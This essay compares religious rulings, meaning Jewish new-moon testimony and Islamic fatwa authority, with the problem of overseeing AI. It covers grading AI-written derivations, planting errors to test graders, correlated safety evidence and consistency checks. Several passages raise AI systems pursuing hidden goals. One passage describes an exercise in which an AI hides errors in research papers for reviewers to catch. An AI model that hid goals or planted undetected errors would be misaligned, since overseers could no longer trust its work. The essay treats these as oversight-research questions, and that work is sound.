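In ancient Jewish practice, a month began when a court accepted witnesses who had seen the new moon. The Mishnah (Rosh Hashanah 2:8–9) tells how Rabban Gamliel, who headed the court around the year 100, accepted two witnesses although nobody could see the moon the following night. Rabbi Dosa called them false witnesses and compared their testimony to claiming that a woman has given birth when her belly is still swollen the next day. Rabbi Joshua agreed with Dosa, which gave him a different date for the Day of Atonement. Rabban Gamliel ordered Joshua to appear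 before him with his staff and his money on the day Joshua thought was the Day of Atonement. Rabbi Akiva told Joshua that the festivals fall when the court proclaims them, whether or not the time is correct, and Joshua went as ordered.

The court's decision fixed the date of the festival but had no effect on the moon. Similarly, an overseer's ruling cannot change whether an AI system is pursuing a hidden goal. Some other questions are more like the date of the festival, because a developer who writes a specification has some authority to settle what it means, such as how much medical detail a chatbot may give. The religious comparison therefore works better for judging whether an answer follows from a specification than for judging whether a system is safe.

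Even so, much of a derivation does not depend on acceptance. Whether other scholars accept a ruling does not affect the accuracy of its quotations, or the fact that Lau's cow cells came from an embryo. Planting errors in such details is therefore still a fair way to test graders. But that test leaves out the most interesting steps, choosing a rationale and weighing principles. Acceptance matters most there, and if the infallibilists were right about unsettled cases, those steps may contain no errors.

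### Who may rule

A ruling's force can also depend on who issues it. *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, a reply to a user from Egypt's state fatwa office, Dar Al-Ifta, permits AI in principle but forbids people to rely on it for a fatwa. Some of the reasons concern how current applications perform: their answers may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings, and the applications follow no sound method and cannot allow for changes in custom and circumstance. Better systems could remove those objections.

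The other grounds concern the mufti himself, who must be Muslim, legally accountable for his acts, honest, upright and able to derive rulings. Dar Al-Ifta cites Ibn al-Salah, a thirteenth-century jurist, for the rule that nobody may rely on a person who lacks these qualities, even if that person is a mujtahid. An AI system could not satisfy this rule by reasoning better.

Nahdlatul Ulama (NU), a very large Indonesian Muslim organisation, objected to following AI's religious advice mostly because it doubted the advice was accurate. Its scholars discussed AI in Jakarta in September 2023, according to *AI dan pentingnya generasi digital non radikalis*, from the news agency ANTARA. The commission's chair, Hasan Nuri Hidayatullah, said that Muslims may ask AI about religion but may not take its answers as a guide to practice, because nobody can yet guarantee that they are true, ANTARA reported.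 He added that non-Muslims build the current systems and that this biases the answers. NU recommended that its members create their own AI, with content from people authorised to give fatwas. Improving AI would do less to answer the objection from Ma'ruf Amin, then Indonesia's vice president. In VOI's *AI's Sophistication Cannot Change The Role Of Ulama In Issuing Fatwa* (2024), he calls AI a tool that cannot make a fatwa, since only an authorised person can.

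The International Islamic Fiqh Academy took up AI at the same Doha session where it ruled on cultivated meat. Its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) permits AI by default on six conditions, among them a lawful purpose, honesty and transparency. The Academy recommended studying whether AI could have legal personality, but did not rule on whether AI may issue fatwas.

Rabbinic writers long ago disagreed about people who rule from books without fully understanding the law. The Talmud (Sotah 22a) calls those who only recite the Mishnah destroyers of the world, because they rule from it without knowing the reasons. Joseph ibn Migash, who taught in twelfth-century Spain, preferred a judge who followed earlier authorities' collected rulings without understanding the Talmud to one who relied on his own mistaken reading of it. Modern rabbis also disagree about machines. Abraham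 would let one issue rulings, while the rabbis who tried Koppel's system wanted it only to provide sources.

Writers on AI fatwas often don't separate the author's standing from the quality of the reasoning. *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2026) reports that ChatGPT leans towards permission, and argues that such programs can never reach a jurist's status. A later model might not have that leaning, but it would still lack the status. Omran and colleagues conclude that language models can neither judge the strength of evidence nor take on the ethical responsibility of ruling. Graders could test the first claim, but no test of reasoning could show the second. *AI, Authority, and Intention in Religious Decision Making*, an essay from Singapore's Islamic council, MUIS, reports the worry that a Muslim who hears the call to prayer through a loudspeaker can know that the person behind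 it had the right intention, but has no such assurance about AI.

Whether a believer may act on a ruling depends partly on who wrote it, but graders can ignore this because authorship doesn't affect whether a verse supports a step in the argument. The experimenter can label AI derivations as exercises, much as rabbis label some of their own analysis "law, but not for practice". AI overseers similarly separate soundness from authority when they judge a safety argument sound without having the authority to release the system.

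A mufti must meet conditions of character because most people who consult him cannot check his reasoning and so depend on his honesty. His community can judge that honesty from his conduct over many years. Overseers who cannot check an AI system's reasoning have no comparable record of conduct to rely on.

### Concepts the grader does not have

Given time, a trained scholar can usually follow another scholar's derivation, since both have learned the same sources and methods. But Bowkis and colleagues warned that arguments about very capable AI systems may use concepts that no human can follow. These arguments may also rest on rules of thumb that a system has learned from patterns in vast amounts of data.

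Religious scholars have occasionally met a new way of reasoning. Al-Ghazali opened his main work on legal theory with an introduction to Greek logic, and wrote that nobody could trust the learning of anyone who had not mastered it. In the next century Ibn al-Salah issued a fatwa against studying logic. According to a story in the biographical literature, he had tried to learn it in Mosul and made so little progress that his teacher advised him to give up. If the story is true, a reader of the fatwa could not have told whether he rejected logic on principle or because he couldn't follow it.

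A developer who collects only verdicts on an unfamiliar argument has the same difficulty. An experimenter could separate the two causes by teaching an unfamiliar method to half of the graders and comparing their verdicts with the other half's.

This answers only part of the objection. Later jurists learned logic and used it routinely, and a layperson who can't follow a Hanafi derivation could learn to with enough study. People can learn every concept in a ruling that people wrote. A method that helps graders who lack training may fail when no amount of training would be enough.

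### Ten findings that share one assumption

A religious ruling can depend on a single step of reasoning, whereas a judgement that an AI system is safe usually combines many studies. These studies can all be wrong at once because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, they may share methods, assumptions, AI authors and human reviewers.

Suppose ten studies each clear a safe system with probability 0.8 and an unsafe one with probability 0.4. If the studies are independent, ten clearances are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. Now suppose all ten depend on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong every study clears the system regardless. The ratio becomes

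$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8^{10}}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.4^{10}} \approx 2$$

A reviewer who started at even odds would put the chance that the system was unsafe at about 0.1%, when it was really 34%. Each study could be correct given its assumption, so checking the studies one at a time would not expose the mistake.

Comparing the studies in pairs may not reveal dependence among them either, because Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group can be dependent even when no two of its members are. For example, if someone tosses a coin twice and records whether the tosses matched, any two of the three results are independent, but knowing two of them determines the third.

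Grading one ruling at a time gives no practice in judging whether several pieces of evidence are independent, a problem religious scholars know from other work. Many people passed on the Prophet's saying that actions depend on intentions, but the accepted chains all run through one man, Yahya ibn Sa'id, who learned it from a single teacher, who had also learned it from a single teacher. Scholars accept the report because they trust these men, but they do not class it with reports that many people transmitted independently at every stage. In Jewish law, two doubts together can permit what one alone would not, but authorities refuse to count the same doubt twice under two descriptions.

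These scholars have an advantage that overseers of AI lack, because a chain of transmission names everyone in it. A reviewer of ten AI-written papers has no list of everything the papers have in common. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them. An experimenter could adapt it by basing a dozen rulings on the same planted misreading of a source. Graders would first try to find the misreading, then learn what it was and say which rulings still stood. This would bring the comparison closer to a safety judgement, but grading would take many more hours.

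### Finding graders who will take part

Scholars' time is scarce. Few people are trained to judge an analogy on a new question, and most of them already have courts, students or congregations to look after. If five scholars each read 100 derivations twice, at half an hour a reading, they need 500 hours in total, and an experiment with two schools needs twice that.

Some graders will also have used AI. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta forbids the public to rely on AI for fatwas, but the country's Grand Mufti writes in Ahram Online's *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence* that he wants to integrate AI into issuing them. A fatwa conference with delegations from more than 80 countries called for muftis with advanced technological skills, according to Dar Al-Ifta's *Egypt’s Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference*. These tools may share the blind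 spots of the model under review, so the experimenter can ask graders to record every tool they use and have some of them work only with books.

Scholars may object to the experiment. Planting a false citation would be offensive if it meant inventing a saying of the Prophet, because a famous report threatens anyone who deliberately lies about him with hellfire. An experimenter could instead alter a reference to a later jurist's manual or remove a source, and should tell graders in advance that the set contains planted errors. Some early Muslim scholars also refused to answer hypothetical questions and told people to come back when the thing had happened, which is another reason to use questions that real people have asked.

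Judging by their wording, neither Dar Al-Ifta's ruling nor NU's appears to forbid such an experiment, since both concern people who would act on an AI system's answer. It would be sensible to check this with both institutions.

### Can consistency reveal errors?

Overseers often treat a contradiction as a sign of error. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said he hopes AI systems can overcome faults in their training data because true things connect with each other and lies do not fit. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) examines the assumption behind this hope, that truths are both consistent (free of contradiction) and coherent (people can infer some of them from others).

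He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a three-by-three grid contains a single cross. Someone who knows that the cross isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row can work out that it isn't in the right-hand column. If a list of truths about the grid omits that last fact, the reader can infer it from the rest, and a false entry will eventually contradict the others.

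Queloz argues that truths about values may not fit together as truths about geography do. He draws on value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who hold that people have many distinct values, that some conflict by their nature, and that no common scale or fixed ranking resolves every conflict. If two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is false. But a person can truly believe that honesty gives them reason to speak and that kindness gives them reason to keep quiet, and they may rightly regret not acting on whichever reason they set aside. It would therefore be harder for an AI system to infer missing values from known ones, and a developer who filtered contradictions out of its training data might also remove true beliefs.

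Queloz's account of regret has a close parallel in Jewish law, in the idea that an overridden duty stays in force. Saving a life takes precedence over the Sabbath, but medieval authorities disagreed about whether the Sabbath's prohibitions still apply in the emergency. Some held that they do not, others that they do but the danger overrides them. If a dangerously ill person must eat meat on the Sabbath, his family may have to choose between slaughtering an animal, which the Sabbath forbids, and serving unkosher meat already in the house. They should slaughter the animal if the prohibition does not apply, but if it is only overridden, they have a reason to choose the unkosher meat as the lesser offence.

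Either position is consistent, though. A derivation would contradict itself only if it treated the prohibition as lapsed in one step and as still in force in another. Honesty and kindness are consistent too, since "honesty favours speaking" and "kindness favours silence" can both be true. Queloz's argument that values are inconsistent is therefore weaker than the argument that they are incoherent, because nobody can infer from those two statements how much each value should count in a new case.

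Schools of law work hard to explain how their rulings fit together. In a textbook Hanafi example, water that a beast of prey has drunk from is impure, and the obvious analogy suggests that water left by a hawk is impure too. Hanafi jurists rule that it is pure, because a hawk drinks with a beak of dry bone, while a beast's saliva gets into the water. They call such a departure from the obvious analogy *istihsan*, or juristic preference, which al-Shafi'i, the founder of the Shafi'i school, rejected. The difference between the two rulings doesn't prove that either is wrong, but a grader would be right to demand a reason for it.

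Coherence is a better check within a school of law than a pluralist about values would expect, because generations of jurists have explained or removed the conflicts within it. But it checks only whether a ruling fits that school, and the conflicting Hanafi and Shafi'i rulings on iron each fit their own.

Consistency checks should be stronger for questions of fact about AI systems than for religious rulings, because two conflicting accounts of whether a system has a hidden goal cannot both be true. Even if the checks performed poorly on rulings, they might still catch false claims about safety. Deciding how much risk to accept is closer to the conflicts Queloz describes. He thinks people cannot hand such decisions to an AI system, because judging what matters most belongs to the person who has to act. Even someone who resolved always to follow the system's advice would have to decide when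 and how to follow it. Believers who follow a mufti hand over much of that judgment, although in a well-known report the Prophet tells a man to consult his own heart whatever rulings people give him.

### Other places to run the test

The same objections apply unevenly to the alternatives.

| Test domain | How anyone learns the answer | What it tests poorly | Who can grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mathematical problems with machine-checked proofs | A computer checks every step | Weighing principles | A few specialists, mainly to check the problem's formal wording |
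| Collections of unsolved questions | Somebody eventually finds and defends an answer | Depends on the question | Whoever knows the subject |
| Secular hard cases | A court decides | Facts that hold whatever judges decide | Many lawyers |
| Tasks that experts can judge and novices cannot | Experts mark the result | Errors that experts share | Many novices, with some experts |
| New religious rulings | Nobody knows until the school rules, if it does | Combining correlated evidence; concepts beyond human learning | Few scholars |

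The objections about acceptance and unfamiliar concepts are easiest to answer in mathematics. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer can then check that each step follows, even if no person understands the whole. An experimenter could give mathematicians proofs in ordinary prose, hide the computer's results, and count how often they approve a bad proof. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 when both are natural numbers, so a carelessly worded statement may be true for a trivial reason. This method also doesn't extend to judging how much weight a principle deserves, because a computer cannot check that.

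The UQ benchmark, released in 2025, collects 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange websites. AI validators screen the models' answers before people review them. The questions arose naturally, as most fatwa questions do, and some are factual, so an accepted answer to them can still be wrong. However, no common method of reasoning applies to all the questions, and some may have gone unanswered only because no expert saw them.

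Secular law is the field most like religious law. It has many more potential graders, courts publish dated judgments with reasons, and few lawyers would see a test as an insult to their subject. The objection about acceptance also applies to secular law. The American judge Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that his court was infallible only because it was final. Legal experts may also disagree about new facts, as the comparisons by sixteen contract professors showed.

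Tasks that only experts can judge, one of the two stand-ins that Bowkis and colleagues recommend, are easier to organise than any of these. The experts can answer at once, but if they all make the same mistake, the experimenter will record it as the truth.

Religious rulings come from several schools that apply different declared methods to largely the same texts, a feature the alternatives mostly lack. A Hanafi and a Shafi'i grader can usually name the principle that divides them, while law professors who disagree may not know why. This is an advantage for experiments on disagreement, but mathematics or contract law would be a better starting point for testing whether a critic helps a grader notice errors.

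### Which methods carry over

| Method | Does it carry over to AI oversight? | Condition | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each citation | Yes | Graders can open every source; omissions need a separate search | Inference; nobody has measured how well scholars do it |
| Mark each step of the reasoning | Partly | Graders can follow the steps, and the steps affect the answer | Mathematics experiments in which the labellers knew the answers |
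| Change a decisive fact and ask again | Yes | The stated reason predicts what should change | Mayne and colleagues' test of 18 models, none of it on rulings |
| Ask for one independent critique | Partly | The critic is better than the unaided grader, and the grader checks the objection | Programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers |
| Keep every verdict with the grader's school and reasons | Yes | Several graders represent each approach | The Mishnah's practice; studies of lawyers that recorded too few reasons |
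| Fix the number of graders in advance | Yes | Nobody resubmits rejected work as if it were new | Probability, and the Talmud's rules on asking a second sage |
| Look for contradictions between answers | Yes, probably better for facts than for values | The answers depend on a common premise | Legal texts and Queloz's argument; no experiment on rulings |
| Wait for a later answer | Only where a mistake does no serious harm in the meantime | The answer does not depend on acceptance alone | One small test on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights |
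| Treat the majority's view as correct | Only for what a specification means | Somebody has given the majority authority to settle it | Legal texts |
| Trust the author's standing | No, for current systems | Overseers would need a long record of conduct | Dar Al-Ifta's conditions for a mufti |
| Combine many findings into one judgement | Grading single rulings does not test it | Graders know what the findings have in common | Bowkis and colleagues' argument, and how scholars class reports about the Prophet |
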